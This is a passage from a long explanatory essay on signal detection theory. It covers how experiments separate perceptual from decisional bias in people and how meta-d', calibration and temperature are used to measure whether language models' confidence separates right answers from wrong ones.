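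Kornbrot found that every measure of bias except Ω differed between the conditions. Across all the confidence ratings, three of the four people moved towards answering "long", as they should have, and one moved the wrong way. Kornbrot doubts the value of a bias measure that stays near zero when people's answers have plainly changed.

But this does not really answer Balakrishnan. If more frequent long lines had changed the evidence, making lines of both lengths look longer, people would also have said "long" more often. The standard measures of bias would have changed even if the criterion had not. The disagreement is over whether the criterion or the evidence changed, and the change in people's answers is consistent with either.

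Mueller and Weidemann (2008) replied more directly in *Decision noise*. They proposed that people cannot apply their criteria consistently, and that this noise hides the shift Balakrishnan was looking for. In the example above, "yes" answers based on evidence above 0 occur on 84% of signal trials and 16% of noise trials. If the observer accidentally gives slightly more than a tenth of these answers the lowest confidence rating, that rating will be more common on signal trials than on noise trials. Ω would then be zero even though the criterion had moved as the theory says.

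Criterion noise may also explain why ROC curves from confidence ratings change shape slightly when signals become more or less common. Critics have held this result against the theory because the shape should stay the same if only the criterion has moved. Benjamin and colleagues suggest that people may hold an extreme criterion less steadily than a neutral one. The slope of the curve would then change with bias even though the evidence stayed the same.

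These replies make it reasonable to keep the idea of a movable criterion, but they don't prove it. Noise that can hide a criterion shift also makes the theory harder to test. Researchers need other kinds of evidence to decide whether a change in incentives affects what people perceive or only what they report.

### Forced choice, ROC curves and changes in bias

A forced-choice test doesn't require a criterion for saying "yes", which could be important in research on patients who struggle to keep one in mind. In an amnesia study that Benjamin and colleagues cite, patients did no worse on early yes/no trials than their memory would predict, but did worse than predicted on later ones.

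A drawback of a forced-choice test is that it doesn't measure where an observer would set a criterion, and many practical decisions are yes/no decisions, such as a doctor's judgment of a single patient. Experiments have also only roughly confirmed that the forced-choice score matches the area under the yes/no ROC curve, and some have found a discrepancy.

Collecting a full ROC curve through confidence ratings lets a researcher measure its slope and calculate d_a. Kornbrot thinks the full curve is unnecessary for measuring sensitivity, because in the line-length data the values from the whole curve almost matched those from the "short" or "long" answers alone. But the comparison covered eight curves, and two measures can agree closely overall while one shifts slightly with the criterion. Such a shift is enough to cause false findings in a large experiment.

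Ratings have their own drawbacks. Levi and colleagues advise using closer to 128 trials per condition than 64, and people's confidence on one trial tends to carry over to the next. People using a rating scale also have to remember several criteria instead of one. Benjamin and colleagues report that people distinguished old words from new ones best when they answered yes or no, less well with a four-point scale, and worst with an eight-point scale. However, Levi and colleagues cite a 2012 reanalysis of data from the same laboratory that found no difference in accuracy between ratings and yes/no answers.

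The remaining option is to keep the yes/no answers and vary the incentives or the proportion of signal trials. This method needs many more trials, and it works only if these changes don't affect the evidence, the assumption Balakrishnan rejected.

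## Is a measured bias a choice about what to report?

Balakrishnan's dispute with the defenders of a movable criterion is hard to settle because a shift in the criterion and a shift in the evidence can produce the same hit and false-alarm rates. Participant B in the face test, for example, had a c of −1.03. B may accept weaker evidence than A before calling a face old. Or every face, old or new, may feel about one standard deviation more familiar to B than to A, and both may require the same level of familiarity before calling a face old.

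An observer answers "yes" when the evidence x exceeds a criterion k. Adding a constant a to the evidence on every trial, signal and noise alike, changes the condition to x + a > k, which is equivalent to x > k − a. Raising all the evidence by a therefore produces the same answers, trial by trial, as lowering the criterion by a, whatever the shape of the distributions.

For bell curves with means μs (signal) and μn (noise) and a common standard deviation σ, the two measures are:

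d' = (μs − μn) / σ

c = [k − (μs + μn)/2] / σ

Adding a to both means leaves d' unchanged and lowers c by a/σ, and so does subtracting a from the criterion k. The hit and false-alarm rates therefore determine where the two distributions and the criterion lie relative to one another, but not where all three lie on the scale. A full ROC curve from confidence ratings doesn't determine this either, because adding a to the evidence is equivalent to lowering every rating criterion by a.

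### An illusion that looks like a response bias

In 2015 Witt, Taylor and colleagues, in *Signal detection measures cannot distinguish perceptual biases from response biases*, illustrated the problem with the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which a line looks longer if the tails at its ends point outwards and shorter if they point inwards. They simulated observers who had to say whether a line was long (7 cm) or short (5 cm). Perceived length varied from trial to trial with a standard deviation of 1.2 cm, and the observers always answered "long" when a line looked longer than 6 cm. Suppose the tails add 0.78 cm to the perceived length of every line, or take 0.78 cm away:

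| | Average perceived lengths | Criterion | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No illusion | 5 and 7 cm | 6 cm | 80% | 20% | 1.67 | 0 |
| Lines look longer | 5.78 and 7.78 cm | 6 cm | 93% | 43% | 1.67 | −0.65 |
| Lower criterion | 5 and 7 cm | 5.22 cm | 93% | 43% | 1.67 | −0.65 |
| Lines look shorter | 4.22 and 6.22 cm | 6 cm | 57% | 7% | 1.67 | +0.65 |
| Higher criterion | 5 and 7 cm | 6.78 cm | 57% | 7% | 1.67 | +0.65 |

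The illusion moves c by 0.65 in either direction, although the observer's rule never changes. The effect is limited to c only if the illusion changes both lines by the same amount. If it changed each line by 13% of its own length, the average perceived lengths would move further apart with outward tails (d' = 1.88) and closer together with inward ones (d' = 1.45), but most of the effect would still appear in c.

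Many psychologists have nevertheless treated a change in c as proof of a change in decisions, and a change in d' as proof of a change in perception. In one example, two objects move towards each other, meet and separate. People can see them either pass through each other or bounce. A sound at the moment they meet makes "bounce" answers more common. Grove and colleagues found in 2012 that the sound changed c but not d', and concluded that it affected decisions. But Witt and colleagues point out that the results would have been the same if the sound had made the objects look as though they bounced.

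The choice of comparison can even change whether an effect is classified as perceptual or decisional. When two beeps accompany a single flash of light, people often report two flashes. Researchers compared trials with two beeps to trials with none, found a lower d' with the beeps, and concluded that the effect was perceptual. Witt and colleagues used the published accuracy scores to compare two beeps with one beep instead. d' was then nearly the same (0.73 and 0.83), but c, converted to the definition used above, differed greatly (about −1.0 with two beeps and 0.6 with one). By the usual reasoning, this comparison would imply that the same illusion was decisional.

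A deliberate decision can also look like an illusion. Morgan, Dillenburger and colleagues (2011) found in *Observers can voluntarily shift their psychometric functions without losing sensitivity* that people could add a constant error to their judgments on purpose without becoming less precise.

Witt and colleagues make an exception for tasks in which noise trials contain no stimulus. An illusion cannot lengthen a line that isn't there, so they expect a perceptual effect to move only the signal distribution and appear in d', leaving c to reflect decisions alone. This is not quite right for the standard c, which is measured from the midpoint between the two distributions. Suppose the noise distribution peaks at 0, the signal distribution peaks at 1 and the criterion is at 0.5, all in standard deviations. If only the signal peak moves, from 1 to 2, d' rises from 1 to 2, but c also falls from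 0 to −0.5. The false-alarm rate is a better guide to decisions here, since it stays at 31% unless the criterion or the noise distribution moves. But it is a good guide only if the manipulation doesn't affect what people experience when no stimulus is present.

A bias can also be a decision with a sensory cause. *Response Bias Reflects Individual Differences in Sensory Encoding* builds on the fact that if one category produces more variable evidence than the other, the best strategy is to choose that category less often. Suppose categories X and Y are equally common, X's evidence has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and Y's has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.5. To be right as often as possible, an observer should put the criterion at about 1.09, which means answering "Y" on only 43% of trials. The usual formula gives a c of 0.24, which looks like a reluctance to say "Y".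 The paper analysed three two-choice tasks, each with more than 440 people, and attributes some of the differences between people's biases to this sensory cause.

### Reversing the answers

To separate the two kinds of bias, a researcher needs another measurement that each bias affects differently. Linares, Aguilar-Lleyda and López-Moliner (2019), in *Decoupling sensory from decisional choice biases in perceptual decision making*, obtained one by changing which answer matched each percept. They showed people a striped patch tilted by up to two degrees from horizontal. On some trials, participants imagined a reference point to the right of the patch and said whether the patch pointed above or below it. On other trials, they imagined the point on the left. A patch turned slightly clockwise points down on the right and up on the left, so the same percept called for opposite answers on the two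 kinds of trial.

Suppose a person sees every patch rotated clockwise by s degrees, and also has a preference for "up" that is worth r degrees of tilt. With the reference on the right, this person needs to see more than r degrees of clockwise tilt before answering "down". With the reference on the left, "up" is the clockwise answer, so the same preference works the other way. The tilts at which the person gives each answer half the time are:

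reference on the right: r − s

reference on the left: −r − s

Each measurement gives a combination of r and s, so both measurements are needed to separate them. The average of the two tilts is −s, and half the difference between them is r. If the tilts are −0.5 degrees on the right and −0.1 on the left, the person sees patches as rotated 0.3 degrees further clockwise than they are and has a preference for "down" equivalent to 0.2 degrees.

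Of the 32 people in two experiments, 30 had a statistically significant bias. All 30 had a sensory bias, and 15 also had a decisional one. In the first experiment, the sensory biases were on average about three times as large as the decisional biases. This ratio may not apply to other tasks. The first experiment mixed eight kinds of trial, and decisional biases were larger in the second, simpler experiment. Linares and colleagues suggest that decisional biases may be smaller when a task is very demanding.

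The method assumes that a decisional preference is for a key or a word. If someone preferred to answer "clockwise", whichever key that required, the calculation would count this preference as sensory. To test for this, Linares and colleagues added trials on which participants said whether the patch was aligned with the imagined reference, so that neither answer meant "clockwise". A person who sees patches rotated should say "aligned" most often when the patch is slightly tilted. The sensory biases from the two tasks were strongly correlated (0.81), which makes a preference for "clockwise" an unlikely explanation.

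It is less clear that a "sensory" bias means the patch itself looked tilted. Linares and colleagues think participants compared the patch with their own internal standard of horizontal. If participants had instead compared it with a point imagined in the same scene, any rotation would have affected both and cancelled out. Someone who sees the patch correctly but has a slightly wrong standard of horizontal would produce the same results as someone who sees it rotated.

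Reversal is also less useful for detection. Horizontal is a natural neutral point for judging tilt, but there is no obvious strength of sensation at which an unbiased person should start reporting a faint light. Asking "Was the light absent?" instead of "Was it present?" can reveal a fondness for the word "yes", as reversed wording can in a language model, but a person who is cautious about claiming to see lights will be cautious in both versions. Forced choice doesn't help either, because someone who sees both patches rotated clockwise can still pick the one with more clockwise tilt.

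### Reproducing what was seen

Another approach is to ask people to show what they saw. Sánchez-Fuenzalida, van Gaal and colleagues (2023), in *Predictions and rewards affect decision-making but not subjective experience*, showed 138 students lines that were slightly shorter or longer than a reference line. After each line had disappeared, a prompt asked the student either to call it "short" or "long" or to adjust a new line to the same length. One group saw lines with Müller-Lyer arrowheads. For another, one category was more common than the other. For the third, one kind of error cost more points. Each student completed one block that favoured "long" and one that favoured "short". The table gives the differences between the two blocks in standard deviations:

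| | Effect on short/long answers | Effect on reproduced length |
|---|---|---|
| Müller-Lyer illusion | 0.67 | 1.29 |
| Unequal base rates | 0.79 | 0.15 |
| Unequal penalties | 1.08 | −0.12 |

All three manipulations shifted the criterion, but only the illusion clearly changed the reproductions. For base rates and penalties, the reproduction data were about four times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one. Weak manipulations cannot explain this, because base rates and penalties changed the answers more than the illusion did. Students did not know which task was coming while they looked at the line, so if penalties had made lines look longer, the reproductions should have been longer too.

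The design also removes some of the reproduction task's faults. A student who always draws lines too long will do so in both blocks, so subtracting one block from the other cancels the error. The researcher must still assume that base rates and penalties do not influence the reproductions in some other way, for example by encouraging students to decide "long" first and then draw a line to match.

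This assumption was false for faint stimuli. Sánchez-Fuenzalida, Jungerius and colleagues ran three experiments with 505 people (*The act of detecting a stimulus contaminates measures of conscious experience*, 2026). Either a dim striped patch appeared for 25 milliseconds or nothing did. In the first two experiments, participants then either said whether a patch had been present or used a mouse wheel to reproduce its contrast, which they could leave at zero. Some saw a small circle that drew their attention to one side just before the patch was due to appear. For others, patches appeared on 90% of trials, or a miss was penalized five times as heavily as a false alarm.

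In the first experiment, all three manipulations increased "present" answers. They also increased the average reproduced contrast, except that the penalties did not change it for the brightest patches. These higher averages alone don't show that people saw more, because the average depends both on how often people reproduce a patch at all and on the contrast they give it when they do. Someone who sets 90 patches out of 100 to a contrast of 0.3 and leaves ten at zero has an average of 0.27. If the same person leaves 30 at zero, the average falls to 0.21, even though the other patches look no different.

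When the researchers separated the two, the attention cue raised the contrast of the patches that people reproduced. Base rates and penalties mainly changed how often people left the contrast at zero, which rose and fell with how often they answered "absent" on the other trials. Sánchez-Fuenzalida and colleagues concluded that people first decided whether anything had been there, and reproduced a patch only if they decided something had.

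But people might also have left fewer patches at zero because they saw more of them. The third experiment therefore kept the displays the same and removed the present/absent trials. Frequent patches no longer affected the reproductions, while the attention cue still did. This is good evidence, though not conclusive, that the effect of base rates had come from the decision. People might see differently when they expect to have to detect something, in which case removing the detection trials would also have removed a perceptual effect. The researchers could not run this test for the penalties, which depend on present/absent answers.

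The attention cue also raised the contrast that participants reproduced on trials with no patch, including in the third experiment. If the reproductions reflect experience, a manipulation can change what people experience on noise trials as well as on signal trials. Researchers then cannot expect every perceptual effect to leave the false-alarm rate unchanged, even in a task where noise trials are truly empty.

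### Response times and confidence

Reproduction works for stimuli with a simple adjustable property, such as length or contrast, but is much harder to apply to a face or a spoken word. Response times and confidence are easier to collect, and researchers have proposed ways to use each to identify perceptual effects.

The proposal for response times relies on the drift-diffusion model, which treats a decision as a running total of noisy evidence. The total starts between two boundaries, one for each answer, and the observer responds when it reaches either. A bias can enter in two ways. The total may start closer to one boundary, which mostly affects fast answers because later evidence can outweigh a head start. Or something may push the total steadily towards one boundary, which biases slow answers too. Some researchers have taken a head start to indicate a decisional bias and a steady push,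 called a drift bias, to indicate a perceptual one.

Sánchez-Fuenzalida and colleagues tested this in 2023 with response times from another 220 people. The illusion produced mostly a drift bias, while base rates and penalties produced a head start, as expected. But base rates and penalties also produced some drift bias, and in one of the three experiments the penalties produced more of it than the illusion did. A researcher who saw only the penalty data from that experiment could easily have concluded that penalties change how long a line looks.

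Chen and Rahnev applied a stricter test in *Signatures proposed to index perceptual effects emerge in a purely cognitive task*, giving 85 people a task in which perception should play no part in the bias. Participants saw a number, such as 138, and judged which of two bell curves it came from. The curves had means of 120 and 140, and each had a standard deviation of 20. Before each number, a cue could state that one curve was three times as likely as the other, or that a correct answer for one curve would earn more points. People can change their answer without misreading the number, so any effect of the cues has to come from how they use it.

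The cues shifted people's choices. In the first experiment, people chose the higher curve 78% of the time when the cue indicated that it was more likely and 23% when the cue favoured the lower one. With reward cues, the corresponding figures were 60% and 42%. Both kinds of cue produced a head start, but also a drift bias, the supposed sign of a change in perception.

Chen and Rahnev also tested a proposal about confidence. People are usually least confident about stimuli near the boundary between the two answers. According to the proposal, the point of lowest confidence should shift if a manipulation changes how stimuli look, but not if it changes only people's decisions. When the stimuli were numbers, however, this point did shift. In the experiment that used only likelihood cues, it was about 136 when the cue favoured the lower curve and about 112 when the cue favoured the higher one.

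This makes sense if confidence reflects the chance of being right. With equal odds, 130 is equally likely to have come from either curve. With three-to-one odds for the lower curve, that point moves to 130 + 20 × ln 3, or about 152, and with the same odds for the higher curve it moves to about 108. Someone who knows the odds should therefore be least confident at a different number after each cue, even if their perception doesn't change. Rewards also shifted the point of lowest confidence, though by less. That shift is harder to explain in this way because rewards don't affect which curve is more likely.

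Confidence shifts in much the same way when people judge lines. Sánchez-Fuenzalida, van Gaal and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence reports during perceptual decision making dissociate from changes in subjective experience*, added confidence ratings to their line task and analysed data from 204 people. The illusion, base rates and penalties all shifted the length at which people were least confident, whether they rated confidence together with their answer or after it. As before, only the illusion changed the lengths people reproduced.

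These results rule out the simple use of either signature, but confidence can still provide some information. Chen and Rahnev argue that if the point of lowest confidence does not move, the bias is very probably not perceptual, since a real change in appearance should affect confidence. The relative size of the effects may also be useful. In the 2025 experiments, the illusion shifted confidence more than answers, while base rates and penalties shifted answers more than confidence. Sánchez-Fuenzalida and colleagues found this pattern in an exploratory analysis of one kind of stimulus, so it needs testing on others before anyone uses it to classify an unknown bias.

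### Which measurements help

Varying when people receive information is another way to separate the sources. Chen and Rahnev describe a 2017 experiment by Bang and Rahnev in which people received information about the likely stimulus either before or after it appeared. Late information cannot change the original sensory signal, so any additional effect of early information would suggest a change in perception. Early and late information had equivalent effects on how people used the stimulus, which suggests that expectations changed only the decision. The method works only if late information does not alter the memory of what the person saw. It can't be used for the Müller-Lyer illusion, because the arrowheads must appear with the line.

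Choices depend only on the difference between the criterion and the shift in the evidence, so they cannot separate the two. Reversed answers narrow the possibilities if the decisional preference stays with the key or word, and reproductions do so if the decision does not affect them. Confidence ratings and response times are weaker evidence because both kinds of bias can affect them in the same direction, even when more data are collected. In each case, the researcher has to justify the assumption from knowledge of the task or from a control experiment, as when removing the detection trials changed the reproductions of faint patches.

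None of these methods is easy to apply to Participant B. Asking B to say "yes" to new faces instead of old ones would reveal a habit of saying "yes", but not a readiness to call faces old. If B adjusted a dial to reproduce how familiar a face felt, B would have to choose how to use the dial. Ratings of familiarity would have the same problem, because a high rating could come from a strong feeling or from a generous use of the scale.

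## Does a language model know when it is right?

Anyone with the study list can check whether Participant B's answers were right, though nobody can check how familiar a face felt to B. Researchers can therefore use confidence ratings to measure how well people tell their own right answers from their wrong ones, as well as how well they tell old faces from new. Psychologists call judging the faces the first-order (or type 1) task and judging one's own answers the second-order (or type 2) task.

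In the second-order task, a right answer is the signal, a wrong answer is noise, and high confidence counts as a "yes". The participant who earlier rated 100 old and 100 new faces was right about 168 of them and wrong about 32. They felt sure of 100 of the right answers and four of the wrong ones, which gives a second-order hit rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 13%. A rating scale with more levels gives a second-order ROC curve with its own AUC, which is 0.5 if confidence carries no information about which answers are right.

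Researchers can measure a language model's confidence by asking it for a rating or by reading off the probability it assigned to the words of its answer. Either number can separate right answers from wrong ones without any self-examination by the model, so "knowing when it is right" here means only that the model's confidence separates them.

### From d' to meta-d'

The usual formula, z(H) − z(F), is unsuitable for second-order rates because it assumes two bell curves, and the evidence behind right and wrong answers does not follow them. Right "yes" answers come from the part of the signal curve above the criterion and wrong ones from the part of the noise curve above it, so both curves have one side cut off.

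The result then depends on how readily the observer reports high confidence. An observer with a d' of 2 and a neutral criterion might report high confidence whenever the evidence lies more than a set distance from the criterion. The formula gives 1.12 if that distance is 0.5 standard deviations, 1.30 if it is 1, and 1.42 if it is 1.5, although the evidence is identical. Barrett, Dienes and Seth (2013), in *Measures of Metacognition on Signal-Detection Theoretic Models*, found the same kind of instability when they varied both the first-order criterion and the confidence criteria.

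The usual alternative is meta-d', which Brian Maniscalco and Hakwan Lau introduced in 2012. Maniscalco and Lau (2014), in *Signal Detection Theory Analysis of Type 1 and Type 2 Data*, set out the calculation:

1. Calculate d' and c from the observer's answers, ignoring confidence.
2. Separate the "yes" answers from the "no" answers. Within each group, find how often the observer was confident when right and how often when wrong.
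3. Imagine an ideal observer who rates confidence using exactly the evidence that produced the answer. This observer says "yes" when the evidence exceeds c, and says it with high confidence when the evidence also exceeds a stricter criterion, k. For "yes" answers:

   confident when right = Φ(d'/2 − k) / Φ(d'/2 − c)

   confident when wrong = Φ(−d'/2 − k) / Φ(−d'/2 − c)

4. Find the d' that would make the ideal observer's confidence most like the real observer's, keeping the ratio of c to d' the same. That value is meta-d'.

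With d' = 2, c = 0 and k = 1, the equations in step 3 give 59% and 14%, close to the participant's 60% and 13%. This participant's confidence reflects nearly all the evidence behind the answers, so meta-d' is about equal to d'.

Maniscalco and Lau also simulated an observer whose confidence was worse than that. The observer's answers had a d' of 2, but they added noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the evidence before the observer rated its confidence. Over ten million trials, meta-d' was 1.07, so the M-ratio, which is meta-d' divided by d', was about 0.5. The ratio can also exceed 1, for example if someone keeps thinking after answering and has better evidence by the time they rate their confidence.

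The comparison with d' is necessary because better evidence makes the second-order task easier. On a fine confidence scale, ideal observers with a neutral criterion have a second-order AUC of 0.66 if d' is 1, 0.80 if it is 2 and 0.90 if it is 3. Someone who compared only the AUCs would conclude that the third observer was much better at judging its own answers, even though all three make perfect use of their evidence.

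M-ratio relies on the assumptions of the standard model, and Maniscalco and Lau showed that unequal spreads in the evidence can look just like a difference in how well people judge their "yes" and "no" answers. They call meta-d' "descriptive but not explanatory", because many different faults could produce the same low value. Barrett and colleagues found that it becomes unstable when rates are close to 0 or 1. In their simulations with 50 trials per person, it was too high or too low depending on which extreme participants they excluded.

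*Measuring metacognitive performance* adds that M-ratio still depends somewhat on performance in the first-order task, and that a person's score varies a good deal between tests with the usual number of trials. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* accepts these criticisms but finds no clearly better measure. Three other measures did about as well, and the rest were worse in at least one important respect.

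### Calibration

Most work on confidence in language models has measured calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy. For example, a well-calibrated model is right on 70% of the answers to which it gives 70% confidence. The standard score, expected calibration error, groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups.

*Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) gives an example of what calibration error misses. Model A states 90% confidence in every answer and gets 90% of them right. Its calibration error is zero, but its second-order AUC is 0.5, because its confidence is the same whether it is right or wrong. Model B is right 80% of the time, and states 95% confidence when it is right and 60% when it is wrong. Its calibration error is 0.16, but a user could identify every mistake from its stated confidence.

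B's fault is also much easier to repair. Someone with a record of B's past answers could relabel 95% as "right" and 60% as "wrong". Relabelling can't help A, because A gives every answer the same confidence. Calibration still matters to a user who must act on a single stated number, such as a 60% chance that a diagnosis is correct, but it doesn't show whether a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

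### Temperature in three small models

*LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, March 2026) tested whether a language model has a setting that moves only its criterion. The obvious candidate was temperature, which controls randomness in the choice of words. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives each possible next token a score, z, and picks one at random with probability proportional to e^(z/T), where T is the temperature. If two tokens' scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring token is about 22,000 times as likely to be picked as the other at a temperature of 0.1, 2.7 times as likely at a temperature of 1, and 1.6 times as likely at a temperature of 2.

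Temperature changes how the model turns its scores into a response, but not the scores themselves. It should therefore act like a change of payoffs in an experiment on people, shifting c without changing sensitivity. Cacioli preregistered this prediction, along with a reason it might fail.

The experiment used two versions of Llama-3-8B, one of them a base model and the other trained to follow instructions, and Mistral-7B-Instruct. Each answered 8,000 factual questions from two collections, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, at seven temperatures from 0.1 to 2.0, which makes 168,000 trials. The evidence variable was the average logarithm of the probabilities that the model had given to the tokens in its answer. On TriviaQA, the second-order AUC rose with temperature in all three models:

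| Model | AUC at 0.1 | AUC at 1.0 | AUC at 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.738 | 0.773 | 0.809 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.620 | 0.713 | 0.764 |
| Llama-3-8B-Base | 0.751 | 0.836 | 0.857 |

Across both collections the rise was between 0.071 and 0.146, far more than Cacioli's limit of 0.016 for "no change". Accuracy fell, with the base model getting 59.2% of the TriviaQA questions right at the lowest temperature and 33.6% at the highest. The reported c also moved, from about −2.9 to −1.4, but Cacioli imposed this criterion on the probabilities, since the models never had to accept or reject an answer.

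In an experiment on people, changing the payoffs leaves the stimulus, such as a tone or a face, unchanged. Changing a language model's temperature changes its answers, which are the stimuli in the second-order task. A high temperature makes a model pick unlikely tokens more often, and this often turns a right answer into a wrong one whose low probability helps identify it as an error. The errors were therefore easier to detect, even though the models had not become better at judging themselves.

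Some made-up figures show how much this could matter. Suppose a model gives 60 right and 40 wrong answers, with an AUC of 0.75. Raising the temperature then spoils 25 of the right answers at random, and all 25 end up with lower probabilities than any right answer. The 40 old errors are as hard to spot as before, but the 25 new ones are easy:

new AUC = (40 × 0.75 + 25 × 1) / 65 = 0.85

Accuracy has dropped from 60% to 35% and the AUC has risen by 0.10, much as in the base model.

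Some of the rise may also come from the analysis. The March paper sorted the log-probabilities into 20 bands of equal width, and answers in the same band count as ties. At low temperatures most answers have high probabilities and fall into a few bands, which would pull the AUC towards 0.5. Cacioli reports that the AUC hardly changed with a different kind of band. But *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, which reuses the same trials, sorted them into eight bands of roughly equal size. With the original scoring of right and wrong answers, it gave Mistral an AUC of 0.855 at a temperature of 1, compared with 0.713 in the March paper.

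The later paper, in its July revision, also found a smaller effect of temperature. It measured the share of uncertainty about correctness that is removed by knowing the confidence. Between temperatures of 0.3 and 1.0, that share barely changed in three of four models, although accuracy fell. Llama's base model was the only one in which it changed much. The finding that temperature is not a pure criterion shift looks secure, since the answers themselves change, but the size of its effect on discrimination looks uncertain.

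The March paper's result on unequal spreads is even less secure. All 42 of its z-ROC slopes were below 1, which would mean that the evidence varied more for right answers than for wrong ones. At a temperature of 1 on TriviaQA, the slopes were 0.57 and 0.63 for the two instruction-trained models and 0.78 for the base model, compared with about 0.8 in human recognition memory. Cacioli proposed that a model has learned some facts thoroughly and others barely, while its wrong answers are all guesses of middling probability. But fitting a pair of bell curves directly to the base model's data gave a ratio of 1.17. The July revision gives a similar slope of 1.18 for the base model, with 0.78 for Mistral and 0.91 for the instruction-trained version of Llama. Models do seem to differ in this respect, but the claim that the evidence always varies more for right answers did not hold up.

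### Which answers were right?

Second-order analysis requires each answer to be marked right or wrong. A computer program did this by comparing each answer with a list of accepted ones, allowing for small differences in spelling. People checked 1,200 of the program's decisions for the March paper. It had accepted only 1.3% of wrong answers, but it had rejected 30.1% of right ones. More than half of these rejections happened because the list was missing right answers, and about a third happened because the answers were long-winded.

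Cacioli argued in March that the misses affected every condition alike, so they would make sensitivity look lower than it was but leave comparisons intact. He withdrew this argument in the July revision. The program had failed when the accepted answer appeared inside a longer sentence, and some models write longer sentences than others, so it missed 53% of one model's right answers and 26% of another's. After a correction, Mistral's accuracy at a temperature of 1 rose from 43% to 56%, but its AUC fell from 0.855 to 0.792. The errors had made Mistral look better at judging its answers than it was.

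The correction reversed one of the March paper's conclusions. Cacioli had called Mistral a better discriminator than Llama's instruction-trained version, based on d_a, the measure that allows for unequal spreads. But the formula for d_a printed in that paper applies the slope to the wrong rate, and the paper's own AUCs were higher for Llama. The corrected AUCs are also higher for Llama, at 0.833 compared with 0.792 for Mistral.

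Earlier versions of *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* also reported that the less accurate a model was, the more its confidence revealed about whether its answers were right. The four models' ranking by accuracy was the exact reverse of their ranking by how much their confidence revealed. This claim disappeared after the scoring was corrected. The rank correlation weakened from −1 to −0.8 on TriviaQA, which means little with four models, and it was zero on Natural Questions. About 18% of the answers that the corrected program still rejects are right, and this share differs between models by a factor of 2.4.

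The paper first used M-ratio but dropped it for a different reason. M-ratio needs a first-order choice between two answers, which a trivia question doesn't offer. The earlier analysis worked around this by calculating both d' and meta-d' from the same table of confidence and correctness, which put their ratio near 1 whatever the model did.

A further difficulty is that a model gives high probability to phrasing it would naturally use, so an answer can score well for being fluent rather than for being true. In the March paper, Cacioli took questions that a model had got wrong and compared the probability of its own wrong answer with that of the listed right one. The right answers were no more probable than the model's own wrong answers, but they were clearly more probable than random wrong answers.

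The first comparison is a harsh test, because a model that tends to give probable answers will rarely give a wrong one unless it assigned the right one a lower probability. The second comparison shows that the probabilities carry some information about which answers are true. A multiple-choice test on 2,000 of the questions also suggests this. Llama's instruction-trained version picked the right answer from four options 97.5% of the time, though the wrong options may have been too easy to rule out.

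### Confidence and risk in three larger models

Tasks with two possible answers avoid most of these problems. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, gave three such tasks to GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. The models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the" from it. After each answer, the model rated its confidence from 1 to 5. Each model completed 20,000 trials of the first task and 10,000 of each of the others.

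| Task | Model | d' | meta-d' | M-ratio | Second-order AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative | GPT-5 | 3.24 | 2.77 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| | DeepSeek | 3.24 | 2.25 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| | Mistral | 3.27 | 2.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Speech or writing | GPT-5 | 2.31 | 2.00 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| | DeepSeek | 2.52 | 1.65 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| | Mistral | 2.30 | 1.77 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Missing "the" | GPT-5 | 2.84 | 2.35 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
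| | DeepSeek | 1.26 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| | Mistral | 1.24 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.55 |

All nine M-ratios are below 1, so none of the models' ratings reflected all the evidence behind their answers, though most reflected a large part of it. The three models have almost the same d' on the first task, so the gap there between DeepSeek and the other two must come from their confidence. GPT-5 had reasoning switched on and DeepSeek did not, which may explain some of the differences between those two.

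Comparing the two tasks shows why the correction for d' matters. GPT-5's AUC drops from 0.87 on the first task to 0.73 on the second because the second is harder, but without the correction, the drop could be mistaken for a serious loss of self-knowledge. Its M-ratio, which includes the correction, stays the same. In one case, the correction reverses a ranking. DeepSeek on the first task has a higher AUC than Mistral on the second (0.80 against 0.67) but a lower M-ratio (0.69 against 0.77).

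Task difficulty lowers the AUC, but so, probably, does using only part of the rating scale, as the models did on the second and third tasks. GPT-5 had a meta-d' of 2.00 on the second task but an AUC of 0.73, whereas an ideal observer with a d' of 2.00 would reach 0.80 on a fine scale. Mistral's ratings fell almost entirely on two of the scale's five points. Longer scales may not help much. *Rescaling confidence* (Cacioli, 2026), which applied meta-d' to models using different scales, found that more than 78% of ratings from 0 to 100 landed on three round numbers.

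In a second set of experiments, Servajean and Servajean told the models that one of the two answers carried a high risk. On every task, GPT-5 became less willing to give that answer. When it had to tell speech from writing, its c was −0.13 with no stated risk, −1.21 when one answer was risky and 1.00 when the other was. If speech and writing were equally common and d' was still about 2.3, a c of 1.00 would be best for someone who thought one error was ten times as bad as the other.

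The other two models' criteria shifted less. On the same task, DeepSeek's c went from 0.05 to −0.43 with a warning that the first answer was risky, and to 0.23 with a warning about the second. Mistral's went from 0.17 to −0.27 with the first warning, but the second had no detectable effect. The paper describes the risk only as high, so we can't tell where the best criterion lay or which model came closest to it.

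The warnings also changed sensitivity in some cases. GPT-5's d' changed by about 40% on the missing "the" task when the first answer was risky, and by 18% in one comparison on the speech task. DeepSeek's changed by 13% in one comparison. In most of the other comparisons, d' showed no clear change. Because the model sees the warning before it processes the sentence, the warning could alter how it reads the sentence as well as how it answers. As with the human observers in the previous section, we can't tell which of these happened from a shift in c alone.

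### When to abstain

A model that can tell its right answers from its wrong ones can put that to use by abstaining, or declining to answer when it is too uncertain. Abstention needs a criterion on confidence, and the way people score the answers determines where it should be. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses λ points and "I don't know" scores zero. If the model has a probability p of being right, answering earns on average:

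p − (1 − p)λ

This is above zero when p exceeds λ/(1 + λ). The same rule gives the best criterion in any yes/no task, with right answers as the signal and wrong answers as noise.

| Cost of a wrong answer (λ) | Answer if confidence exceeds |
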